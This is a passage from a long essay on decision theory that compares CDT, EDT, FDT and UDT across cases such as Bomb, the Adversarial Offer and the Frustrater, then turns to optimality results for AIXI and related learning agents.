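Caring about the real woman's fate doesn't settle the matter for a causal theorist either. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* studies CDT agents who think they may be in a predictor's simulation, and who judge how likely this is by the expected number of copies in each position. When a problem involves only exact copies, the policy with the highest prior score is always one that such an agent can stick to, though there may be others. Bomb has two:

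- If the woman expects to take Left, she should be almost certain that she is the simulation, since the real woman would hardly ever see a bomb. Taking Right would then plant a bomb for a real woman who is going to take Left. So she takes Left.
- If she expects to take Right, she is about equally likely to be the simulation or the real woman. Taking Left would save $100 in the first case and kill her in the second. So she takes Right.

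### How an agent gets into the problem

Demski replies to MacAskill that a decision problem should come with a definite procedure for putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". He thinks the right test of an agent is how well she does over the whole construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor and her error rate, so it also includes the outcomes in which the box is empty. If MacAskill had described only a box with a bomb and a box that costs $100, UDT would take Right. CDT and EDT treat this as the same problem as Bomb, but for UDT it is a radically different one.

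Some decision problems cannot arise for some agents. If the predictor never erred, a woman who would take Left could never face a bomb there, because the predictor would have foreseen her choice and left the box empty. Demski thinks this can be an advantage of a decision theory, since it makes some bad situations impossible.

Demski compares the woman who burns to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favor, loses, and complains that the bet now looks irrational. The comparison supports the policy better than it supports the act, because the gambler has already lost and can't take the bet back, whereas the woman can still save her life for $100. Demski has to answer that she can't benefit from being someone who takes Left and still be able to back out, because the simulation would back out too.

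For a precise model, Demski uses a one-player game tree, with branches for chance events and for the player's choices. A complete strategy for the tree is optimal if it has the highest expected payoff from the start. A stricter standard, *subgame optimality*, also requires each choice to be best from the point where the player makes it. UDT requires a strategy to be optimal from the start but doesn't require subgame optimality, which the case for taking Right relies on. Demski says such trees can't represent unfair problems, so his standard needs no separate definition of fairness. He acknowledges that the model doesn't cover games with several players or an agent's uncertainty about logical facts.

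*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) argues that decision theory becomes game theory whenever a predictor asks what an agent *would* do in a situation that may never arise. It compares such cases to the question of whether to pay a blackmailer. Being willing to take Left works like being known to refuse to pay, since it nearly always keeps the bomb out of the box.

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to keep FDT's advice without calling it rational to burn. He first removes the ambiguity in Bomb by specifying that the predictor asked what the agent would do *on seeing a bomb*. He then proposes that everyone should commit, as soon as possible, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment takes Left out of loyalty to her past self, and may agree that the act is irrational.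 Schmied thinks this gives the same practical advice as FDT, though he prefers a different account.

The proposal makes the dispute less stark. But a causal theorist's commitment, like Son-of-CDT, wouldn't cover predictions made before it, and the predictor in Bomb is long dead. Schmied replies that people can mostly ignore this problem, because nobody has predicted them accurately enough to distinguish this commitment from adopting FDT. That is true of actual people, but in Bomb, by stipulation, the predictor was that accurate.

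### When the best policy depends on what is common

The prior matters most when a predictor in one problem rewards an agent for what it would do in another. In Newcomb's Revenge, the demon fills the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Some forum posters also call this "anti-Newcomb", but it differs from the anti-Newcomb problem discussed earlier, in which Omega never examines the player.

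Suppose an agent will face Newcomb's problem with probability *q* and Newcomb's Revenge otherwise, that she can tell which one she is in, and that both predictors are perfect. She should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge whatever else she does. The only question is what to do in Newcomb's problem:

- One-boxing there is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 × (1 − *q*).
- Two-boxing there is worth $1,000 × *q* + $1,001,000 × (1 − *q*).

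| Chance of Newcomb's problem | One-box in it | Two-box in it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900,100 | $101,000 |
| 50% | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| 10% | $100,900 | $901,000 |

One-boxing is the better policy only if *q* is above about 50.03%. So under this standard, the right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on how likely the agent was to meet other predictors. An agent who thought Newcomb's Revenge more likely should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and leave with $1,000, even after learning that she will never meet the vengeful demon. An agent who follows her prior has to account for problems she knows she isn't facing, which a CDT agent can ignore. It is also hard to see how anyone would estimate the relative frequency of two kinds of predictor that nobody has met.

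### The Weird Random Newcomb Problem

*Weird Random Newcomb Problem* describes a case in which several common arguments for UDT conflict. Omega has a huge but finite set of numbered programs. Each takes two numbers as input and answers "one box" or "both boxes". Omega picks a program at random, runs it with its own number as both inputs, and fills the opaque box if the program answers "one box". The player is also a program from the set. It receives its own number and the number of the program Omega picked, so the two numbers are equal if Omega picked the player.

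There are two arguments for taking one box when the numbers are equal. The first is that the player and Omega's program are the same, so the player controls what both do. The second is that Omega's program always sees equal numbers and the player hardly ever does, so a program that sees them is almost certainly the one Omega is running, and should answer "one box" to fill the box for the player. But a programmer who writes the player in advance should make it take both boxes.

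One commenter shows why with a set of only two programs. Both take two boxes when the numbers differ. When the numbers are equal, the first takes one box and the second takes both.

| | Omega picks the first | Omega picks the second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is the first program | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Player is the second program | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |

These averages are the same as for equal chances of facing Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge, and for the same reason. Another commenter observes that every program in the large set has an "evil twin" that makes the opposite choice, and that Omega is as likely to pick the twin as the player. One-boxing therefore fills the box when Omega picks the player and leaves it empty when Omega picks the twin. The two effects cancel, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 on average.

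Under the prior standard, a program should therefore take both boxes, even if it sees equal numbers and will get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. The commenter traces the conflict to two different probability distributions. The program's choice has no overall correlation with what Omega's program does before it sees the numbers, but the correlation is perfect once it sees that the numbers are equal.

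The advantage of two-boxing is $1,000 divided by the number of programs, which a critic complained is unimaginably small, but in the two-program version it is $500. A stronger criticism is that the problem doesn't say how Omega selects the player. If one-boxing programs were even slightly more or less likely to become players, that difference could easily outweigh the advantage. Demski's demand for a construction applies here too, and the original statement of the problem doesn't fully meet it.

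### Whose prior, and from when

Demski sometimes defines the standard by the agent's own prior and sometimes by the prior that defines the decision problem, and the two can differ. An agent who wrongly expects mostly vengeful demons is optimal by her own prior when she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even though she ends up with less money. Using the problem's prior avoids that result, but then someone other than the agent has to supply it.

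Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that agents with different priors may also fail to coordinate. Suppose two drivers are heading at each other. If one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both swerve, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets −10. A driver who thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will go straight expects 2.35 from going straight and 1.95 from swerving. If both drivers think this and, before learning more, commit to the policy that is best by their own priors, they crash.

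Yudkowsky replied that being updateless never requires anyone to avoid information. An updateless agent learns freely and reacts to what she learns in the way her past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the past self still has to decide which information future choices should depend on. In a game of Chicken, for example, if one driver plans to swerve on learning that the other is committed to driving straight, the other has a reason to commit. Soto thinks any rule that settles when choices should depend on such information must rely on the agent's beliefs.

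A commenter suggested a compromise in which agents update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe, so that thinking harder never does harm. Soto doubts there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information, or that all other agents would respect it.

The date of the prior also matters. In an example from Schwarz, the prior dates from before the agent's birth. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children.

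Suppose that a happy life without children is worth 100 to the man, a miserable life with them 40 and never existing 0. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance his father followed FDT, and that if his father didn't, the man was born whatever his own policy. A policy of having children is then worth 40, and a policy of not having them is worth 30% of 100, or 30. But the man already exists, and not having children is worth 100 under a prior that takes this into account. An agent who uses the earlier prior has children and gets 40 instead of 100.

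A prior can also be too early because the agent may not yet have thought of some possibilities. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility should revise her prior to include it, then use the revised prior to reconsider her plan. An agent who had never thought about predictors could then take account of their error rates when she heard of them, without updating on the bomb in front of her. Soto thinks such proposals still require the agent to judge from her current beliefs which commitments are safe.

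## The Adversarial Offer and the test of not giving money away

Scoring policies by expected payoff requires a prior, and people can disagree about which one to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer built a test on a more modest standard, under which a theory fails only if its followers knowingly lose money when they could have declined to play. They accept that no theory can earn the most in every situation, as Skalse's two-box problem illustrates. But an agent who falls short in such a problem may only have earned less than a rival, without giving away money she could have kept.

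A CDT agent who meets Omega in Newcomb's problem leaves with $1,000, and he would never pay more than that to play, because he expects the opaque box to be empty. He can also reply that no Omega will turn up, so two-boxing costs him almost nothing. But if CDT agents would lose money to somebody, that person has a reason to look for them.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither, and he cares only about his expected winnings. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box that she thought he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and both of them know this. He has no coin or other random device whose outcome she can't predict.

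Whichever box he buys contains the $3 only if she was wrong, so it is worth 0.25 × $3, or 75 cents, on average. He pays $1 for it, so he loses an average of 25 cents. EDT and FDT agents both make this calculation and buy nothing.

A CDT agent treats the contents as fixed. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy nothing, B1 and B2, respectively.

- B1 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂.
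- B2 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁.
- These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more.

He therefore thinks at least one box is worth $1.50 or more, so buying it looks at least 50 cents better than walking away. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance she predicted he would buy nothing, a 50% chance she predicted B1 and a 30% chance she predicted B2. He then thinks B2 is 70% likely to be full and worth $2.10, so he buys it. Once he has paid, his purchase is evidence that she predicted B2. He now agrees with her that the box is worth 75 cents, and he regrets buying it.

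Causalists can't explain the CDT agent's losses here the way they usually explain why one-boxers end up richer, by saying that Omega gave the richer agents better options. Walking away costs nothing whatever the boxes contain, and the CDT agent could have done it too. Causalists can still point out that one of the boxes always contains $3, so people who walk away are refusing to pay $1 for it. But those people have no reliable way to pick the box with the money.

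### Making the loss certain

An average loss may not persuade a causalist, since CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a *Dutch book*, a set of deals that together lose money for certain. The buyer regrets his purchase immediately, so the seller could charge him a small fee to cancel it. But a buyer who sees this coming may not buy at all, so Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra deal before the offer.

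The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she says she will cancel Tuesday's offer if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He knows all the rules, but he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. If he refused to pay and then bought neither box, he would lose nothing.

But he knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. Because that purchase is still in the future on Monday, he judges it as an onlooker would and expects to lose 25 cents. Losing 20 cents is better, so he pays. An EDT agent who knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so Oesterheld and Conitzer blame Tuesday's choice rather than Monday's.

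(Some people think a bookmaker in a genuine Dutch book shouldn't know more than the customer. To meet this objection, a third party can make the prediction and fill the boxes, so that the seller knows no more about them than the buyer does.)

### Being hard to predict

The seller only has to predict a CDT agent slightly better than chance, which weakens a causalist's objection that no one could predict him well enough. He always buys a box, so she would be right half the time by guessing, and with any higher accuracy she can set the prize so that she profits. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. He thinks at least one box is worth $1.05 or more, which is above the $1 price, so he buys. The box he buys is full only 45% of the time, and she makes about 5 cents on average.

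Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people. By October 2020 it had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has his code, she can predict him perfectly. A causalist who insists that CDT agents must be unpredictable would have to say that no such program can follow CDT.

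If the buyer could toss a coin whose result the seller couldn't predict, he could use it to choose a box and make 50 cents on average. But CDT never requires him to toss it. When the boxes look equally good, CDT permits a toss, but it also permits choosing alphabetically, and a buyer who does that loses. The seller can also watch him and empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose his dollar, so a CDT agent goes back to picking the box that looks better. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that noticing a coin toss is harder than predicting a choice.

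Or a causalist may say that CDT isn't meant for such cases, as a car isn't meant to be driven underwater. This reply is awkward because the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causalists think shows the advantage of their theory.

### Deliberating until belief and choice agree

Another reply is that the buyer stopped thinking too soon. Joyce makes this point in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* about cases from the philosopher Andy Egan, in which CDT seems to recommend choices that the agent knows she will regret. Joyce thinks Egan misapplies CDT by making agents commit to a choice before they have used all their information, including what they can learn from their own inclinations.

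Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, describes how such deliberation works. The agent finds the option that looks best, becomes a little more confident that she will choose it, revises her beliefs about the prediction and calculates again, until nothing changes. In the Adversarial Offer, leaning toward either box makes the other look better, so the buyer ends up equally inclined toward both. Each box then looks at least 50% likely to be full, and buying either one still looks at least 50 cents better than buying neither, so deliberation alone will never make him walk away.

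Solomon finds the same result in the Frustrater, a similar case from Spencer and Wells. An envelope contains $40, and two boxes contain $100 between them. If the predictor expected the agent to take one box, the other contains the $100. If it expected her to take the envelope, each box contains $50. The expected values CDT assigns to the boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth more than the envelope by CDT's measure, but people who take a box usually find it empty.

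Solomon thinks the envelope appeals to us because we dislike risk, even when the payoffs are in utility rather than money. If CDT lets agents give extra weight to bad outcomes, as the philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed, a deliberating agent can end up about 85% sure that she will take the envelope. That may explain our intuitions about the Frustrater, but it doesn't help Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer, who is assumed to be risk-neutral.

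In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz argues that the buyer in the Adversarial Offer should stay undecided. He thinks an option is rational only if it maximizes expected utility at the moment of choice, and if the buyer is sure he will buy a box, or sure he will walk away, that option fails this test. If the seller can't predict how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, has no reason to pay on Monday, and does better than an EDT agent.

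If she can foresee it, no choice is stable, and neither is indecision. Schwarz doesn't find it appealing to say that buying a box is then right. He says walking away is intuitively better, though he could understand the view that rationality gives no verdict. On either view, CDT doesn't recommend the loss. But a causalist who wants to say that walking away is better needs a further principle, because whatever the buyer believes about the boxes, at least one of them has a higher causal expected value than walking away. And if rationality gives no verdict, a predictable buyer gets no advice, whereas EDT advises walking away, which costs nothing.

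### Whether losing money shows irrationality

Causalists can also accept the loss and deny that it counts against them. Agents often rank the same options differently at different times. Before Omega examines her, a CDT agent would pay to bind herself to taking one box, and afterwards she takes both. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't hold this against her, because by then she can no longer influence the prediction. But in their case the seller made the prediction on Sunday, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer's view changes only because CDT evaluates a present choice differently from a future one.

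EDT agents also pay to avoid their own later choices. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow imagines an EDT agent playing a version of Newcomb's problem on behalf of an orphan, Oliver. She may take only one of two boxes, and the richer box always contains $10 more than the poorer one. People who take the poorer box average $90 and people who take the richer one average $20, because the predictor is generous to the first group. Oliver has looked inside and may tell her what he saw. She knows that if he does, she will take the richer box, so she would give up $60 of his money to keep him quiet. By Oesterheld and Conitzer's reasoning, she has some excuse, since hearing what is in the boxes would change her evidence.

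In Gallow's main example, causalists lose money. Boxes A, B and C stand in a circle. A predictor who is right 80% of the time leaves nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one and a bill for $100 in the one after that. Once the agent has picked a box, an assistant offers to swap it for the next one for $60. According to CDT, the swap is worth $70, so a causalist pays. But whichever box people end up with, they break even on average before the fee, and the causalist could have picked the other box for free at the start.

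Gallow concedes that causalists can't blame poor opportunities here, because someone who refused to swap would do better in the same environment. He compares the case to a tragedy of the commons, where people who each choose rationally bring about a result that is bad for all of them. Here the people are the agent's earlier and later selves. Schwarz rejects the comparison because both selves want the largest total payoff. He thinks the setup favors EDT agents. If the predictor expects a CDT agent to pick A and swap, she leaves the bill in A, but if she expects an EDT agent to pick A and keep it, she leaves A empty.

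Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, rejects CDT but still thinks that a perfectly rational agent can accept a sure loss. He takes his example from Ahmed. A clear box contains $10. An opaque box contains $50 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a $50 debt if it expected her to take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on the predictor. She can risk $75 to win $25 if it was right, or risk $25 to win $75 if it was wrong. Her total payoffs are:

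| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only, bet that it was right | $75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box only, bet that it was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

The predictor is right 90% of the time, so a CDT agent will bet that it was right whichever boxes she takes. If she thinks the $50 and the debt are equally likely, she expects to lose $25 by taking one box and $15 by taking both. She takes both and loses $15 for certain, although another pair of choices would have won her $25 for certain. Spencer finds neither of her choices irrational. Her later self knows which boxes she took and so has different beliefs about the prediction. The two selves are in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma.

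Spencer thinks this excuse fails in a case he calls Two Rooms. An agent can enter Room 1 and get $35, or enter Room 2 and face the Frustrater. A CDT agent expects that in Room 2 she would pick an empty box, so she enters Room 1, even though she could take the $40 envelope in Room 2. If she thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, both her earlier and her later self value every option in Room 2 above $35, so a conflict between them can't explain her choice. Spencer objects that a rational agent always prefers a decision in which she can be sure of getting $40 to one in which she can get only $35.

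The Monday offer has the same structure as Two Rooms. If the buyer pays, he loses 20 cents, and if he refuses, he faces a decision in which he can be sure of losing nothing. I think this is the most convincing way to state the case against CDT, because it doesn't assume that every exploitable agent is irrational.

### How much the test settles

A causalist can also change her theory and still take both boxes from Omega. Suppose the buyer chooses a whole plan on Monday and follows it on Tuesday. He won't pay the 20 cents, because buying nothing on either day is a better plan whatever the boxes contain. But a plan of buying a box looks better still, so he avoids the certain loss and takes an average loss of 25 cents instead. Planning this way gives trivial decisions too much importance. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, Omega examines her on Friday, and she faces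 the boxes on Saturday. A plan chosen on Thursday would have her take one box, but without the peppermint decision she would take both.

It works better to have the buyer consider several sets of probabilities instead of one, including a set on which B1 is probably empty and a set on which B2 is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Each box then looks like a bad buy, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more under every set of probabilities.

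| | Newcomb's problem | Adversarial Offer | Monday offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Buys a box | Pays 20 cents |
| CDT with worst-case probabilities | Both boxes | Walks away | Refuses |
| EDT | One box | Walks away | Refuses |
| FDT | One box | Walks away | Refuses |

So a theory can pass the test whether it recommends one box or two. But combining two-boxing with playing safe may cause problems elsewhere. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, merge Newcomb's problem with the Frustrater to show how hard it is to defend both two-boxing and taking the envelope. EDT and FDT also pass, though they disagree about the smoking lesion and the Bomb case. Someone who refused every trade would pass too. And the test doesn't settle the anti-Newcomb problem, because an XDT agent gets $1,000 or $1,000,000 there and loses no money either way.

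Clifton and DiGiovanni argue more generally in *Winning isn't enough* (2024) that no notion of winning singles out one way of forming beliefs and making decisions. They say Dutch book arguments show at most that an agent who avoids sure losses acts *as if* she were maximizing expected utility under some prior. The arguments don't establish which prior she should have, or that she must use one to decide. She could instead use a set of probabilities to rule out some plans, then choose among the rest on other grounds, such as moral ones.

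A commenter asked whether such an agent would still be safe from sure losses if she kept recalculating her plan. The reply was that she would also have to rule out plans that were dominated from her earlier point of view. But it is disputed whether her earlier point of view should constrain her later choices. A footnote in *Winning isn't enough* mentions the philosopher Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", which treats a person at different times as different decision-makers, so that Tuesday's buyer has no duty to spare Monday's buyer a loss.

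Clifton and DiGiovanni find other meanings of "winning" no more decisive. A method's past success is a reason to trust it only if whatever made it work still applies. Gut feeling may be a good guide to people's characters but a bad one to the stock market, and deciding which kind of case one faces requires beliefs that don't come from the track record. Choosing a theory because its verdicts feel right isn't a way of measuring its performance. They conclude that people also need principles they accept for their own sake, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Even the rule against dominated strategies may be one of these, since *How to not do decision theory backwards* uses it as an example of an intuition that someone might report simply to express how compelling a norm seems.

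One reader objected that nobody thinks avoiding dominated strategies is enough to settle how to act. That may be true, but Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for FDT by claiming that it gets more utility, and Clifton and DiGiovanni have this kind of claim in mind. Another reader defended talk of winning as a reminder that some choices prevent the situation in which one would make them, as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. But causalists deny that this is a reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so they won't accept a count of winnings that assumes it is.

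## Asking only to be undominated, or to do well in the long run

Statisticians have a similar impossibility result that doesn't involve predictors. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate an unknown number from ten noisy measurements, each with a variance of 1. She judges an estimator, which is a rule for turning measurements into a guess, by its average squared error. If she guesses the mean of the ten measurements, the error is 0.1 whatever the true number is. If she ignores the measurements and always guesses 5, the error is zero when the true number is 5 but 225 when it is 20. Any other fixed guess also has zero error when it is right, so an estimator with the lowest error for every true number would need zero error for all of them, which no rule can achieve with noisy measurements.

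Statisticians respond in several ways. Some require only that an estimator be *admissible*, their word for undominated. Others average its error over a prior for the true number, or look for the estimator with the smallest worst-case error. They may also restrict the class of estimators, for example to unbiased ones, whose guesses average out to the true number whatever it is. This excludes "always guess 5", and if the noise follows a bell curve, the mean is the best of the estimators that remain. (A rule against unfair problems restricts the problems instead of the competitors.)

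Admissibility doesn't exclude "always guess 5", because any estimator with zero error at 5 must also guess 5 every time. Yet it does exclude some sensible estimators, such as using the separate sample means to estimate three or more numbers at once. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that some other rule has a lower total error than these means, whatever the true numbers are. Admissibility excludes even less when agents have to learn how their environment works.

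### Every policy is undominated

The best-known theoretical model of such an agent is Hutter's AIXI. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, in a slightly extended sense, and gives more prior weight to environments with shorter programs. It updates these weights with each observation and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, counting distant rewards for less. No computer could run AIXI, but Hutter proved in 2002 that it is Pareto optimal, or undominated.

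Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. For a clever policy to dominate a lazy one, the two must act differently at some point after the same history. Suppose that at step 40 the lazy policy presses left and the clever one presses right. Then there is an environment that produces the same observations and rewards up to step 40, and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever to any policy that pressed left at that step and 0 forever to any that pressed right. The lazy policy does better there, so the clever policy doesn't dominate it. The environment's program only has to store a short history and one action, so it exists even if the lazy policy is uncomputable.

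Unlike Skalse's two-box problem, this environment doesn't simulate anyone. Any policy that presses left at step 40 collects the same rewards from then on, so the problem is fair even by a causal theorist's standard, and excluding unfair problems wouldn't rule it out. For every possible choice, the class of all computable environments includes one that rewards it. An agent that never does anything is undominated in this class, and so is one that tries to get as little reward as possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to policies that randomize, and notes that the same difficulty arises in much smaller classes of environments.

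Weighting the environments by a prior produces a ranking, and AIXI comes top if the prior is its own. But that prior favors environments with shorter programs, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter show that an unfortunate choice of language can make AIXI behave terribly. Their "dogmatic" prior gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some chosen policy, but gives no further reward once it deviates. If AIXI is 99% sure that it is in this environment, it will follow the policy as long as it expects more than about 1% of the maximum reward from doing so. Because it never deviates, it never learns that deviating wouldn't end its rewards. In a task that rewards correct predictions of bits, such a prior can make AIXI predict only a third of them correctly, while an agent that guesses at random gets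 half right.

### Eventually doing as well as possible

We might hope that a good agent will eventually recover from a bad prior. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* in the strong sense if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its expected future reward and the most it could get from its current position shrinks to zero. The weak version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes if they become rare enough.

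Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no deterministic policy meets the strong version in all deterministic computable environments, for any computable way of discounting future rewards. In one environment, pressing "up" always gives a reward of ½ and pressing "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop pressing "down" many times in a row. But in another environment, a long enough run of "down" after that point unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it keeps getting about ½ and never discovers the larger reward.

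The weak version is achievable under some ways of discounting, but not by a deterministic agent that a computer could run. An environment could compute which action such an agent is about to take and give a reward of 1 for any other action, so the agent would always get 0. This is essentially Skalse's construction, repeated forever. Lattimore and Hutter also show that if an agent looks further ahead as it gets older, even the weak version can be impossible.

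Randomizing helps an agent meet the strong version. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent, Inq, that does so in all computable environments, provided there is a limit to how far ahead it looks. Inq explores at random, and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

But an asymptotically optimal agent may still do very badly. The standard compares an agent with the best it could do *from where it is now*, so an agent that walks into an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that the standard practically forces agents into such traps. They assume that the true environment never lets the agent earn near-maximal rewards forever. A strongly optimal agent must then try everything again and again, because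 however often a course of action has failed, the agent can't ignore some computable environment that fits everything it has seen and in which one more try leads to maximal rewards forever.

Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent keeps trying something that has a 1% chance of destroying it each time. Its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. It can avoid destruction only if it eventually loses any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing many others. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. By never testing this, he gave up asymptotic optimality.

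AIXI may avoid this fate because it isn't asymptotically optimal. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it always gives 0. An agent that discounts each step by 10% should try the second action at the beginning. After a failed try at step 100, it is 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and another try would reduce its expected value from 0.5 to at most 0.46. So it stops trying, which Cohen and colleagues find reasonable even though it may miss the higher reward forever.

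The agent Mentee meets a more modest standard by doing at least as well as its mentor in the long run. It explores only by letting the mentor choose its actions, and does this less and less often. The guarantee compares Mentee only with its mentor, so its value depends on how good the mentor's judgment is.

### Agents inside their environments

AIXI's guarantees also hold only if the true environment belongs to the class it considers. AIXI isn't computable, even in the extended sense that defines this class, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, a world that contains a second AIXI may fall outside it. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) instead treats the environment as a computation that runs the agent as one of its parts.

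*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a simple way to put AIXI inside its world. The paper's "joint AIXI" tries to predict its own actions and the resulting observations as a single sequence. Its actions then count as evidence about its environment, much as they do for an EDT agent. But this can interfere with learning. Suppose the agent's reward always equals its last action, which is either 0 or 1. If someone chose the actions adversarially, joint AIXI might never become reliably confident of this rule.

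Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem for deterministic environments. Nobody knows whether it also does so for environments that involve chance, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a harmful sequence of actions itself. Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an earlier variant that uses a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that may answer some questions at random. This variant can consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, so it can learn about them in the ordinary way, but it still needs unlimited computation.

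### Testing what rivals promise

Oesterheld and colleagues give a standard that an agent with limited computation can meet, even when its rewards depend on what it is like. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each time it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

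- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and the total shortfall between promises and rewards in those tests grows without limit.

In the problem where one option gives ½ for certain and the other gives 1 only if the agent's own program chooses the certain option, the agent might test two hypotheses. Hypothesis A recommends the certain option and promises ½. Hypothesis B recommends the other option and promises 1. Whenever the agent tests B, its program has chosen the other option, so the agent gets 0. After ten tests, the agent has received 10 less than B promised and has good reason to reject it. Testing A always yields the promised ½, so the agent can't go on estimating less than ½. Its estimates can't be too high on average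 either, so it must actually average ½, which it can do only by taking the certain option nearly every time.

An auction is one way to build such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so even a discredited hypothesis can eventually bid again. Suppose there are only two bidders, and in round *n* A gets an allowance of 1/*n* and B gets 1/(4*n*). B then wins only about seven of the first million rounds.

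This standard doesn't compare an agent's earnings with what a different agent would have earned. A rival with another program could take the uncertain option and get 1, but B gets no credit for that, because this agent gets nothing when it follows B's advice. For the same reason, the agent takes one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem, since "take both boxes" can't yield $1,001,000 when Omega predicts each test. In a repeated anti-Newcomb problem, the agent learns to take one box and gets $1,000,000 if Omega simulates an exact copy of it, including everything it has learned. If Omega always simulates some other program that takes one box, the agent learns to take both.

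A more common standard in the theory of learning is to minimize *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and the reward the best option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can go wrong in the same way as uniform optimality. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent who always one-boxes gets ¾ but would have got 1 by two-boxing, so her regret is ¼. An agent who always two-boxes gets ¼ and has no regret, because one-boxing would also have given her ¼. Minimizing regret here means accepting the lowest reward available, just as XDT must accept $1,000 to ensure that no rival does better.

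The theory's guarantees hold only in the limit, so they don't constrain any finite number of decisions, including a choice that comes up only once. The agent also can't meet the standard for every hypothesis. It needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise, one of them could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it.

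It also doesn't determine how two such agents will treat each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that they can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, they may learn to cooperate or may end up with barely more than 1 each.

### Guarantees against predictors

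Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to handle some of the same difficulties. AXRP (2021), a podcast that interviewed Kosoy, introduces it as a framework for agents whose environment may not be among those they can consider, or may simulate them and treat them better or worse depending on what they would do. When an infra-Bayesian agent has no basis for choosing a single probability distribution, it uses a set of them and picks the policy whose worst expected result across the set is highest.

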